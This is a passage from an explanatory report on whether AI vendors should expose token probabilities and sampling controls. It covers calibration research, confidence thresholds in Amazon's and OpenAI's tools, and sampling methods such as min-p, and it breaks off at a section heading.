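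*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) suggests that DeepConf's score mostly measures the length of an attempt, which a developer can count without logprobs. Mallappa used a much smaller model to generate 16 attempts at each of 500 maths problems, then measured how often a correct attempt scored higher than an incorrect one at the same problem. DeepConf's score, which is based on the least confident stretch of each attempt, ranked the correct attempt higher 58.5% of the time on one set of problems and 62.5% on the other. Preferring the shorter attempt did so 71.5% and 63.6% of the time. After Mallappa removed the effect of length, DeepConf's score did no better than chance. The score depends on length because the lowest point of confidence in a long attempt tends to be lower than in a short one.

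Mallappa's model had 1.5 billion parameters, and many of its attempts were shorter than DeepConf's 2,048-token window, so the result may not hold for larger models and harder problems. But until someone compares DeepConf with length in those cases, its gains are weaker evidence for exposing logprobs than the judging results. DeepConf also needs logprobs for the reasoning itself, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not provide those for their latest reasoning models.

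### Amazon's face-matching threshold

For years, Amazon's Rekognition has compared photos of faces, returned a similarity score from 0 to 100, and let developers decide what score counts as a match. By default, though, it returns only matches that score at least 80.

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US rights group, tested Rekognition with that default by comparing every member of Congress against 25,000 arrest photos. The ACLU's *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* reports that the software wrongly matched 28 members. Nearly 40% of the false matches were people of colour, who made up only 20% of Congress.

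Amazon blamed the 80% confidence setting, which a spokeswoman quoted by Connecticut Public (2018) said was acceptable for "hot dogs, chairs, animals" but not for identifying people. A year earlier, a blog post Amazon wrote with an Oregon sheriff's office had used 85%. Amazon now advised police to use at least 95%, then raised this to 99% the next day, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test*. Amazon then repeated the test at 99% with a collection of faces 30 times larger and reported no false matches, according to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018).

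A similarity score is easy to misread as a probability. The ACLU's test compared some 535 members with 25,000 photos, which makes about 13 million comparisons. Its 28 false matches were therefore a rate of about two in a million, but about one member in 19 was falsely matched because each was compared with so many people. A threshold that works for checking one employee against one badge can therefore be far too low for searching a police database. The cost formula requires the probability that a match is genuine, which depends on both the score and the size of the database.

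The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, the only police customer Amazon had acknowledged, did not follow the 99% advice either. It told Gizmodo that it used no threshold and treated results as leads that were not enough for investigators to act on by themselves. According to *About-Face*, an analysis by the US watchdog Project On Government Oversight, Amazon had helped design the office's system, which returned the five closest faces however low they scored. Business Insider reported that deputies did not see the scores. But one correct match in the office's slides had scored 96.03, so a 99% threshold would have hidden it.

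The default threshold deserves much of the blame for the ACLU's result. It applied to a tool that compares only human faces, so Amazon's point about hot dogs seems irrelevant. Amazon's guidance was also poor, since it changed twice in two days and contradicted its own earlier example. The developer's freedom to choose a threshold mattered less. If Amazon had returned only a yes or no at 80, the same false matches would have appeared and no customer could have raised the threshold. Freedom did play a part in Washington County, but the problem there was that deputies had no score to look at. Gizmodo found no evidence that the office had abused the system.

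In June 2020 Amazon announced a one-year ban on police use of the tool, Fortune (2020) reported, and in May 2021 it extended the ban indefinitely, according to Computer Weekly. Other customers kept access to the scores. AWS now tells them that a false match and a missed match may have different consequences, and suggests testing thresholds on their own labelled photos. Its example thresholds are 95 for verifying identity and 80 for finding relatives in holiday videos. AWS's *CompareFaces*, the reference page for developers, still lists a default of 80 and recommends having a person check any match that could affect someone's rights.

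### OpenAI's moderation scores

OpenAI offers developers a free model that checks text and images for harmful content. For each of 13 categories, such as harassment and violence, it returns a yes-or-no flag and a score from 0 to 1. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide suggests starting with the overall flag, then using the scores to decide what to log or send to a person. It tells developers to treat the scores as "signals for your application's policy, not as an automatic blocking decision".

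OpenAI's moderation scores let developers set their own rules for violent images, which is close to the argument from decision theory. A children's game and a war museum should not have the same rule. In *Moderation*, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, so the museum might accept it while the game blocks it. OpenAI does not offer the same choice on GPT-6 Astra, perhaps because that model is presumably much more valuable to copy.

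The guidance has gaps, though. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a forum thread, a developer asked why OpenAI had flagged an image for violence at a score of only 0.35. The developer wanted to allow harmless pictures of things like weapons and skulls. The flag evidently does not mean "more than 50% likely". OpenAI's documentation previously warned that the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities", according to a passage quoted in *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*. The current guide omits this warning and calls the scores the model's confidence.

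Accuracy also varies by category. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) scores each category on a measure that combines how many flags are correct with how many harmful items the model catches, across all cut-offs. The scores range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, where 1 is perfect. Using one cut-off for every category would therefore be a mistake, but OpenAI does not recommend separate ones. It also warns that developers may have to adjust their cut-offs when it upgrades the model. Cut-offs need retesting after every upgrade, and a developer who doesn't retest them could end up worse off than one who simply uses the flag.

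### Are API limits a policy choice?

*Don't Blame the Model* (2026), an essay published by O'Reilly, argues more broadly that restricted APIs are partly at fault for unreliable results that people blame on models. According to the essay, vendors could offer the logprobs, full reasoning, prefill and format control that open-weight models allow at little cost, so withholding them is a policy decision rather than a technical necessity.

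The essay recommends that vendors return at least the top 20 logprobs for every token of the output, including the reasoning. Even 20 may be too few for sorting items into many categories. It also recommends extending structured output, which most APIs limit to the JSON data format, to any format a developer can define, such as legal chess moves. It says most customers are happy with a simple chat interface, so it suggests adding a separate, more advanced one for the rest.

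Forcing a format guarantees that another program can read the answer, but the answer may still be wrong. Logprobs help the developer decide whether to rely on it. The essay does not measure how much either feature would improve reliability. The best evidence here is from Wang and colleagues, whose gains of 4 and 7 points are useful but come from one kind of task and old models.

The essay also acknowledges the vendors' concerns. A developer who can write the start of a reply may be able to trick the model into a harmful answer, and the essay suggests screening such requests with a separate classifier. It accepts that logprobs would also make distillation easier, letting a competitor train its own model on the outputs more quickly. It argues that this should not be an excuse for withholding tools that people need in medicine and law, and warns that developers may leave for open models. But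 it does not estimate how much logprobs would help a competitor, and without that estimate it is hard to say whether vendors are wrong to withhold them.

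## Do token probabilities measure how likely an answer is to be right?

A cost threshold works as intended only if the probability it is applied to is accurate. Token probabilities are often accurate for models that have had only their initial training. Post-training usually makes them too high, and hidden reasoning can push them so close to 1 that they are almost useless for judging whether the answer is right. Developers can correct some of these errors with their own labelled examples.

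### Calibration and how to measure it

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the answers it gives 80% are correct. One answer can't settle the matter, because even a perfectly calibrated model gets one in five of those wrong. Researchers instead group many answers by stated probability and compare each group's average with the share that were correct. Here is a made-up example with 100 answers:

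| Average stated probability | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group. With $n_m$ answers in group $m$ and $N$ in total:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{share correct}_m - \text{stated probability}_m\right|$$

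The example gives 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.115, so the stated probabilities are off by 11.5 percentage points on average. A perfect score is 0.

A score can also have a good ECE and still be useless for telling correct answers from wrong ones. In the example, 72 of the 100 answers are correct. A model that gave all 100 a probability of 0.72 would have an ECE of 0, but a developer couldn't use it to choose which answers to check. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) warns that this can happen in practice when a model's scores bunch together near its average accuracy. A second measure, AUROC, detects this problem. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

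### Three meanings of one number

Wagner and Abend (2025) argue in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* that researchers confuse three things a token probability could represent: how often a phrase comes next in text, how often a model should give an answer, and how likely a statement is to be true.

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the probability a model should give the token "heads" still depends on the model's task. A model that imitates writing should continue "The coin landed on" with "heads" as often as writers do, which may be well over 60% of the time if people prefer to write about heads. A model that has to guess the next toss should say "heads" every time, because that is right 60% of the time, whereas saying "heads" 60% of the time and "tails" 40% would be right only 52% of the time.

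Text can misrepresent the world even when its writers are honest. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. They also argue that a model answering questions should always give its best answer, however uncertain that answer is. If it estimates that a date of birth is 60% likely to be right and no other date comes close, it should give that date every time. On this view, papers that compare such a model's token probabilities with its accuracy hold it to a standard it was not meant to meet.

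The way a model is trained helps explain when the probabilities match. Suppose "yes" is the correct answer to a certain kind of question with probability $p$, and the model says "yes" with probability $q$. Initial training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The average penalty is

$$-p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q),$$

which is lowest when $q=p$. Reinforcement learning, a common part of post-training, might instead give the model one point per correct answer. Its average reward is then

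$$pq+(1-p)(1-q),$$

which keeps rising with $q$ whenever $p$ is above 0.5, so the best choice is $q=1$. In practice, vendors usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which limits how far this goes.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) builds a theory on the first half of this. If a model is 70% confident on some set of questions but right on only 60%, it could reduce its penalty by lowering its confidence on all of them, and initial training should make such an easy improvement. That would explain why models become calibrated without being trained for it. The theory also suggests that Wagner and Abend's distinction matters less before post-training, at least for questions that the training text mostly answers correctly.

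### Marbles in a bag

*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) tested the third meaning with problems where the prompt fixes the right probability. In one, somebody reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones. The probability of red should be 50.3%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%. A model would also favour red if it were trying to guess the colour, but the researchers had told the post-trained models to match their probabilities to the numbers.

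None of the 12 models did well. A simple rule that gave 70% to the more numerous option beat them all on the marble problems and on similar ones, such as which tree lightning struck. Post-training made the models much more likely to answer with one of the listed options, but it also made them put too much probability on a single option.

Some models were also biased toward particular answers. When the prompt listed purple first and white second, GPT-4o mini put most of its probability on purple for all 100 pairs of numbers, including those with more white marbles. A developer might therefore get a different probability of fraud by asking whether a payment is "fraud or honest" than by asking whether it is "honest or fraud". Averaging the probabilities from both versions should reduce this error, at twice the cost.

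The task needed very little maths, so newer models' much better maths may not be enough to fix the problem.

### What post-training does to calibration

The best-known evidence is OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which describes GPT-4 as "highly calibrated" before post-training on part of a multiple-choice test called MMLU, and says post-training made its calibration significantly worse. GPT-4's probabilities still had some use. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that on US medical exam questions, answers to which GPT-4 gave a probability of about 0.96 were right 93% of the time. Answers to which the older GPT-3.5 gave a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

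*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) repeats the comparison on newer open-weight models. It also separates the effect of post-training from that of the chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into the user's turns and the model's. The table shows the ECE on MMLU.

| Model | Before post-training | After, no chat template | After, with chat template |
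|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Post-training caused most of the loss in calibration, although it also raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points. The loss varied a lot. It was smaller for the larger model in each family, and Llama 3.1 70B's probabilities were still fairly well calibrated at the end.

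Part of the problem seems to be that models favour their own answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model a question and an answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and measured the probability of "true". That probability was 15.8 points higher on average when the answer appeared in the model's turn than when it appeared in the user's. A developer can therefore get a better estimate by pasting the model's answer into a new message as if a user had written it.

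In tests of up to 20 open-weight models, Müller and colleagues found that many post-trained ones put nearly all their probability on a single option for almost every question, which they call polarisation. Mistral's models were an exception. Polarisation is a worse failure than overconfidence because a fully polarised model gives its correct and wrong answers about the same probability, whereas an overconfident model may still give its correct answers higher probabilities.

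Calibration gets worse on harder questions. Sneiderman (2026), in *What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities*, tested 11 models on multiple-choice questions and found expected calibration errors (ECEs) from 0.066 to 0.564. On GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 91% confidence but got only 39% right. Sneiderman is one developer and the main test had only 167 questions, but a 52-point gap is too large to be due to chance.

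None of these measurements covers the GPT-6 models, and outsiders can't make them for Claude because it returns no logprobs. Greater capability alone is not a good reason to assume that newer models are better calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues found no link between accuracy and calibration among models without post-training when the models answered without reasoning first.

### Asking the model how sure it is

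Wagner and Abend argue that explicit statements are the right place to look for the chance that something is true. If so, a developer could ask the model for a percentage, which requires no logprobs. Their argument is sound in principle, because a stated percentage is at least meant to describe the world, but in practice the percentages models give have been poor estimates.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared logprobs with stated confidence in four models that answered without reasoning, including GPT-4o. Logprobs separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80. For stated confidence, the AUROC was 0.53 to 0.65 when the models chose from ten confidence labels and 0.51 to 0.68 when they gave a number from 0 to 100. Gemma 4 31B gave its confidence as 100 more than 98% of the time on one test, so a developer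 could learn almost nothing from the number.

Kumaran also asked each model, in a separate step, whether to show its answer to a user or say "I don't know". The confidence a model had stated earlier usually predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, so it seems to measure how likely the model is to stand by an answer. Kumaran found the same pattern in four reasoning models, so asking such models for a percentage is a weak substitute for the logprobs that vendors withhold.

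### One answer in several wordings

In most applications, a model can word the same answer in several ways, which divides the answer's probability among them. Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.50, "It's Paris" 0.30, "The capital of France is Paris" 0.15 and "Lyon" 0.05. The most likely wording has a probability of only 0.50, although the model answers Paris 95% of the time. The first token's probability is no better a guide, since "The" could begin almost any answer.

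Adding up the probabilities of every possible wording is impractical, so Nakkiran and colleagues estimated the total by sampling. They generated 50 replies to each question, used another model to group those with the same meaning where necessary, and treated the largest group's share of the replies as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 experiments, models without post-training were nearly always well calibrated by this measure when they answered directly, whether in a word or a full sentence. Post-trained models were often overconfident.

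The kind of post-training also affected calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the original Mistral 7B and a version trained to imitate example answers were both better calibrated than a third version that had also been trained to favour the preferred answer in pairs of answers. This fits the theory, because imitation uses the same logarithmic penalty as initial training.

Developers with access to logprobs must still decide how to combine them when an answer has several tokens. They could multiply the probabilities, average them, take the lowest or use only the first. Sneiderman tried five methods, and the choice changed a model's ECE by 0.15 to 0.29, enough to turn a well-calibrated model into a badly calibrated one. Multiplying is especially risky for long answers, because even a correct one ends up with a probability close to zero. The simplest solution is to have the model answer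 with a single token, such as "A" or "B", whenever the task allows it.

### What the top 20 leave out

Reporting only the top 20 tokens usually matters less than it sounds, even though it leaves out almost the whole vocabulary. Sneiderman ran four open-weight models that could return about 99,000 logprobs per token, then cut the lists to various lengths. For multiple-choice questions, the top five gave the same expected calibration error (ECE) as the full list.

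In open-ended text, however, the top 20 tokens left out more than 1% of the probability at about one position in five. This distorts measures that depend on the whole distribution, such as the number of plausible next tokens.

The list also puts an upper limit on the probability of a missing label. If the twentieth and last token in the list has a probability of 0.0004, any token outside it has at most that probability. That is low enough to rule out a missing "fraud" label at any sensible threshold. The limit is less help to a developer sorting messages into 50 categories, who may need to rank labels that don't appear.

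### After hidden reasoning

Reasoning is a bigger problem than truncation. The final token's probability depends on the one chain of reasoning the model generated before it, so an API could report 0.99 for the answer every time, even if seven chains in ten end in "yes" and three in "no".

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) had three small Qwen3 models reason through common-sense and content-moderation questions, 64 times per question. In 95% to 99.9% of runs, depending on the model and the questions, the model gave its final answer a probability above 0.99, whether or not the answer was right.

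They then replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from a different question that had led to a different answer. The model switched to the new answer at least 92% of the time, still with a probability close to 1. It was evidently copying the conclusion without checking whether the reasoning was relevant to the question. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same problem in a planned comparison of token probabilities with accuracy. The probabilities were badly biased once the reasoning had stated the answer.

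*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) measured calibration at successive steps of a reasoning chain and found that it got steadily worse. Exposing the logprobs of the reasoning as well as the answer would therefore not necessarily solve the calibration problem.

Findings differ on whether reasoning makes probabilities useless. Müller and colleagues found that gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early and became polarised, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several options and kept their probabilities spread out. The Qwen3 finding is hard to reconcile with Yaldiz and colleagues' results for that model. The two teams used different questions and prompts, which may explain the discrepancy, but for now a developer can't assume that a result for one model and task will apply to another.

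Training can also reduce the problem. Yaldiz and colleagues changed reinforcement learning so that, after a wrong answer, it pushed the final token's probabilities towards an even split between the options. For Qwen3-8B on moderation questions, this gave an ECE of 7.1 points, compared with 10.7 for ordinary reinforcement learning, and accuracy barely changed (88.5% compared with 88.8%). Training the model to give the label directly, without reasoning, lowered the ECE further to 3.9 points, with an accuracy of 88.1%. For a task like this, a developer who needs a usable probability might reasonably do without the reasoning.

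### Does this justify withholding logprobs?

The evidence supports a warning in the documentation, and perhaps leaving logprobs off by default for reasoning models. Many developers would read a token probability of 0.99 as a 99% chance that the answer is right, and some would remove a human check because of it. The case for refusing logprobs altogether is weaker, because returning them doesn't change the answer and a developer with labelled examples can test whether they are useful.

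The argument also applies only when a model reasons before answering, so it doesn't explain why Anthropic offers no logprobs even on older models that can answer directly.

Developers without access to token probabilities can still estimate a more useful number, the share of runs that produce a given answer, from text alone. They can run the question ten times and count the answers. This costs about ten times as much as a single run and gives only a rough estimate. If the true share is 70%, the standard error is about 14 points, and reducing it to 5 points would take about 84 runs.

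Agreement between runs can be high even when the answer is wrong, because a model may make the same mistake every time. Still, Müller and colleagues found agreement the most reliable of the four methods they tested on long answers. Nakkiran and colleagues found that, by this measure, post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on school maths and overconfident on harder problems. The two results are compatible because, in their main comparison, Müller and colleagues tested whether accuracy rose with agreement, which it can do even if 70% agreement doesn't mean 70% accuracy.

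### Correcting the scores

A miscalibrated score can still be useful if answers with higher scores tend to be right more often. The developer needs past answers known to be right or wrong, and a formula that converts each score into how often answers with that score were right.

For a yes-or-no question, the usual starting point is the logprob of "yes" minus the logprob of "no", called the log-odds. A method called temperature scaling divides this by a number $T$ and converts the result back into a probability:

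$$p_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x/T}},\qquad x=\text{logprob(yes)}-\text{logprob(no)}$$

The developer picks the $T$ that makes the known outcomes most probable. This is the same operation as changing a sampler's temperature, but the developer does it afterwards on their own computer, so the API only has to return the logprobs. A common variant, Platt scaling, also adds a constant to correct a general lean towards "yes" or "no". Suppose the best $T$ for a bank's fraud model is 3:

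| Raw probability | Log-odds | Divided by 3 | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 0.98 | 3.89 | 1.30 | 0.79 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 2.30 | 0.91 |

With a threshold of 0.90 for freezing an account, all three customers qualify on their raw scores, but only the last does after the correction. Temperature scaling keeps the scores in the same order, so it can't improve a poor ranking. If a model gives nearly every case 0.999, as a polarised one might, there may be nothing left to correct. An AUROC close to 0.5 on the labelled cases would show this.

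The method needs enough labels. If 80 of 100 cases with similar scores turn out to be fraud, the standard error of that rate is 4 percentage points. With 16 of 20, it is about 9. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) warns that corrections like this can't be guaranteed to work when labels are scarce. It suggests using unlabelled examples, with the better-calibrated model from before post-training as a guide. This is possible with open-weight models whose makers publish both versions, but not with a model sold only in its post-trained form.

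The labelled cases should also resemble the ones the system will handle. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, found that temperature scaling reduced the calibration error of two early language models on data similar to their training data. On unfamiliar data, changing how the models were trained helped instead. A correction fitted to card payments may therefore fail on bank transfers.

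### When the model changes

A correction is also only valid for the version of the model it was fitted to. Suppose an update doesn't change how the model ranks payments, but gives 0.999 to payments that used to get 0.98. The old formula would give these payments a 91% chance of fraud when the true figure is still 79%, and the bank would start freezing accounts it should leave open. Fitting a new $T$ would fix this, but the bank would first have to notice that the probabilities had changed.

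The software company Variance reported a more serious loss in May 2025. A confidence signal it had been using from an OpenAI model disappeared when it moved to GPT-4.1 mini. The company's post, *Alignment is not free* (2025), attributed the loss to post-training, but its author called this explanation "more of a hunch" in an online discussion. One reader pointed out that OpenAI's earlier models had also been post-trained, and that the post had raised distillation as another possible cause.

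This is one developer's experience, and it doesn't show that updates usually have this effect. Whatever the cause, a new $T$ can't restore a lost signal. A developer who keeps the labelled cases can run them through each new version before switching. If the AUROC stays about the same, they can refit the correction, and if it drops sharply, they can stay with the old model for as long as the vendor offers it.

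## What is gained and lost when developers control sampling?

Controlling the sampler, unlike reading token probabilities, changes the text a model produces. Developers want this control to make output more varied, try better sampling rules, adapt a model to their own material, improve its reasoning and get repeatable results. The evidence for most of these gains is weaker than advocates suggest. Vendors reply that their models work best at the settings used in training, but they have published little evidence for that either.

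### Can temperature restore variety?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a slogan or a metaphor, and collected 50 responses to each at temperature 1 and a top-p of 0.9. They scored how similar the responses were in meaning, on a scale where responses to different requests score 0.1 to 0.2. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of the Qwen model wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

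A higher temperature helped only a little. When Jiang and colleagues raised it to 2 and used min-p, which discards the least likely tokens, 61.2% of pairs still scored above 0.8.

Raising the temperature is an imprecise way to make a model's word choices more varied. Suppose a model writing a metaphor about time gives "river" a probability of 0.90 and ten other images 0.01 each. Temperature 2 takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results, which lowers "river" to 0.49. But if post-training has pushed "river" up to 0.999 and the other ten share the rest, temperature 2 lowers it only to 0.91. A higher temperature would lower it further, but an API applies the same temperature to every token in the reply, including those where only one word is right. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence explaining that rainbows come from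 the refraction, reflection and dispersion of light, where the probability of "light" falls from 98.3% at temperature 1 to 34.4% at temperature 3.

The lack of variety may be less severe than the similarity scores suggest. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked at pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. Two responses can therefore score high mainly because they are about the same subject. Nobody has measured how varied people's answers to the same requests would be. People may also repeat familiar ideas, as the comparison of time to a river dates back to Heraclitus.

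The models' outputs are repetitive, though. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time from 15 recent models mentioned a river, as did 90.2% of the metaphors that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 open-weight models.

Changing the prompt helped somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues got the largest effect by telling the models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to think of the metaphor most language models would produce and then do something different. With these prompts, the share of classifiable responses that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, and that rise could be due to chance.

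A better method may be to ask for ten metaphors in one reply and have a program pick one at random, which requires no control over the sampler. Of the 750 responses in their sample, 132 offered several metaphors instead of one, and 26 of the sample's 37 images appeared only in those lists.

### Min-p and the dispute over it

Top-p can let in a lot of junk at high temperatures, because the junk then makes up much of the total probability. Min-p instead compares each token with the most probable one. With $b$ for a number the developer chooses, usually 0.05 to 0.1, it keeps token $i$ only if

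$$p_i \ge b \times p_{\max}$$

The min-p cut-off rises and falls with the probability of the model's most likely token. In an example sentence about rainbows, at temperature 3, top-p still allowed "water" and "moisture" as the next word, while min-p allowed only "light" and "sunlight".

Nguyen and colleagues, who proposed min-p, compared it with top-p on graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and school maths problems (GSM8K). The table gives the accuracy of Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, in per cent.

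| Temperature | GPQA, top-p | GPQA, min-p | GSM8K, top-p | GSM8K, min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.0 | 29.2 | 36.1 | 35.2 |
| 1 | 25.0 | 25.9 | 27.7 | 30.9 |
| 1.5 | 24.8 | 28.1 | 0.7 | 18.4 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 26.3 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 24.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Min-p kept the model's answers readable at temperature 3 on GPQA. The large gap between the two methods at that temperature isn't evidence that the model could still solve the problems, because each question has four options and guessing would get about 25% right. On the maths problems, where guessing doesn't help, both methods did best at the lowest temperature in the table.

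Nguyen and colleagues also had 54 people rate stories from a larger model, and reported that min-p beat top-p on both quality and diversity. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the raw ratings and found that Nguyen and colleagues had left out a third of them, which were for stories sampled with a temperature but no cut-off. At temperature 1 and the more diverse settings, those stories scored 7.96 out of 10 for quality, against 8.02 for min-p and 7.67 for top-p. Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 comparisons between min-p and the other two methods, and only one was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

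Schaeffer and colleagues also suspected that min-p had benefited from more tuning. They reran the maths problems on models from four families, at 31 temperatures, and compared each method's best score across the same number of settings. Min-p scored about the same as the others. After Nguyen and colleagues pointed out a problem with the prompt format, a second run found min-p ahead for two of 12 models. Nguyen and colleagues also ran a new human study, which they consider a confirmation. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p led in that study only at settings where it scored lower than it did at other settings.

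Both sides' data are compatible with output quality falling more slowly with min-p as the temperature rises. Schaeffer and colleagues are right that this matters little to a developer who can choose a lower temperature. It would matter to someone who needs a high temperature for variety, but the *Artificial Hivemind* results suggest that even then the extra variety is modest. Most developers therefore lose little without access to min-p.

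### Adapting a closed model with a small one

A company that wants a model to write in its house style can describe the style in a prompt or, where the vendor allows it, pay to train the model further. Hiranandani, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models*, propose another way, called Plugin. The company trains a small model on its own text and runs it alongside the closed one. At each step, a program multiplies the two models' probabilities for each token and rescales the results to add up to 1. With $b_i$ for the closed model's probability and $r_i$ for the small model's:

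$$p_i=\frac{b_i\,r_i}{\sum_j b_j\,r_j}$$

Suppose an outdoor clothing company is generating a description that begins "This jacket is", and only three tokens are possible:

| Token | Closed model | Small model | Product | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "durable" | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| "tough" | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| "rugged" | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.29 |

"Tough" gets the highest combined probability, though neither model ranked it first. To train the small model, the company passes its own text through both models, compares the combined probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts only the small model. The small model therefore learns how the company's writing differs from the closed model's, and doesn't have to write well by itself.

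Hiranandani and colleagues report that Plugin beat the alternatives they tried on four text-generation datasets and three models. They treated these models as closed but must have been able to read their logits, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on a current commercial model. Post-training could make such a model harder to steer. If the closed model gives one token a probability of 0.999 and the company's preferred token 0.001, the small model has to give the preferred token about a thousand times the probability it gives the other before the preferred token becomes the more likely choice.

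They also argue that some companies don't want to give a vendor private data to train a model on. Plugin solves only part of this problem, because the company keeps the small model but still has to send its training text through the closed model to get the probabilities.

A developer could do part of this without seeing any logits, because setting a token's logit bias to $\log r_i$ has the same effect as multiplying its probability by $r_i$ and rescaling. But the small model's probabilities change at every step, so the developer would have to send a new request with new biases for each token. Training the small model by this method would still require the closed model's probabilities.

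### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried to get better reasoning from a model that had not been post-trained by changing only how they sampled from it. Their method raises the probability of each complete answer to a power and rescales the results. With a power of 4, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

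This differs from a low temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a solution can start with algebra, which has a probability of 0.6, or with a diagram, which has 0.4. Algebra can lead to six different answers, each with an overall probability of 0.1, while the diagram always leads to the same answer. A temperature of 0.25 raises the probabilities of the first step to the fourth power, so the model starts with algebra 84% of the time. If the complete answers are sharpened instead, the model uses the diagram 98% of the time, because the diagram's answer is four times as probable as any of the others.

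A program can't list every possible answer, so the method starts with a draft and improves it. It picks a point in the draft, has the model rewrite everything after it, and chooses between the two versions using a rule that favours the more probable one. Karan and Du found that a single answer produced this way was about as good as one from a model trained with reinforcement learning, and sometimes better.

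The method takes a lot of computation. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) used it with 16 blocks of text and ten rewriting steps after each block. If each step rewrites half of the text so far on average, the model generates more than 40 times as many tokens as for one ordinary answer. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, point out that many of these steps are wasted because they restart where the next token is almost certain, so their version concentrates on the uncertain places. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes another version that is 7 to 40 times faster than the original and did at least as well in 13 of 16 tests.

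The gains may also not carry over to harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* tested the original method on AIME, a maths contest for strong high-school students, using a small model that had not been through post-training. On the 30 problems from 2025, accuracy was 13.8%, compared with 9.6% for ordinary sampling and 13.3% for taking the most probable token each time. On 90 older problems it was 10.0%, no better than ordinary sampling and slightly worse than taking the most probable token. The share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Any method that selects for probable text runs this risk because, as Holtzman and colleagues found, repetition makes further repetition more probable.

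Most customers of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google would probably gain little from Karan and Du's sampling method, even if it works well, because these vendors sell models that have already been through the reinforcement learning it was meant to replace. The method is more useful to people with open-weight models that lack this training. It also needs logprobs and a way to restart partway through a reply, and Google, like Anthropic, now rejects requests that end with a partly written reply.

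### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee the same answer

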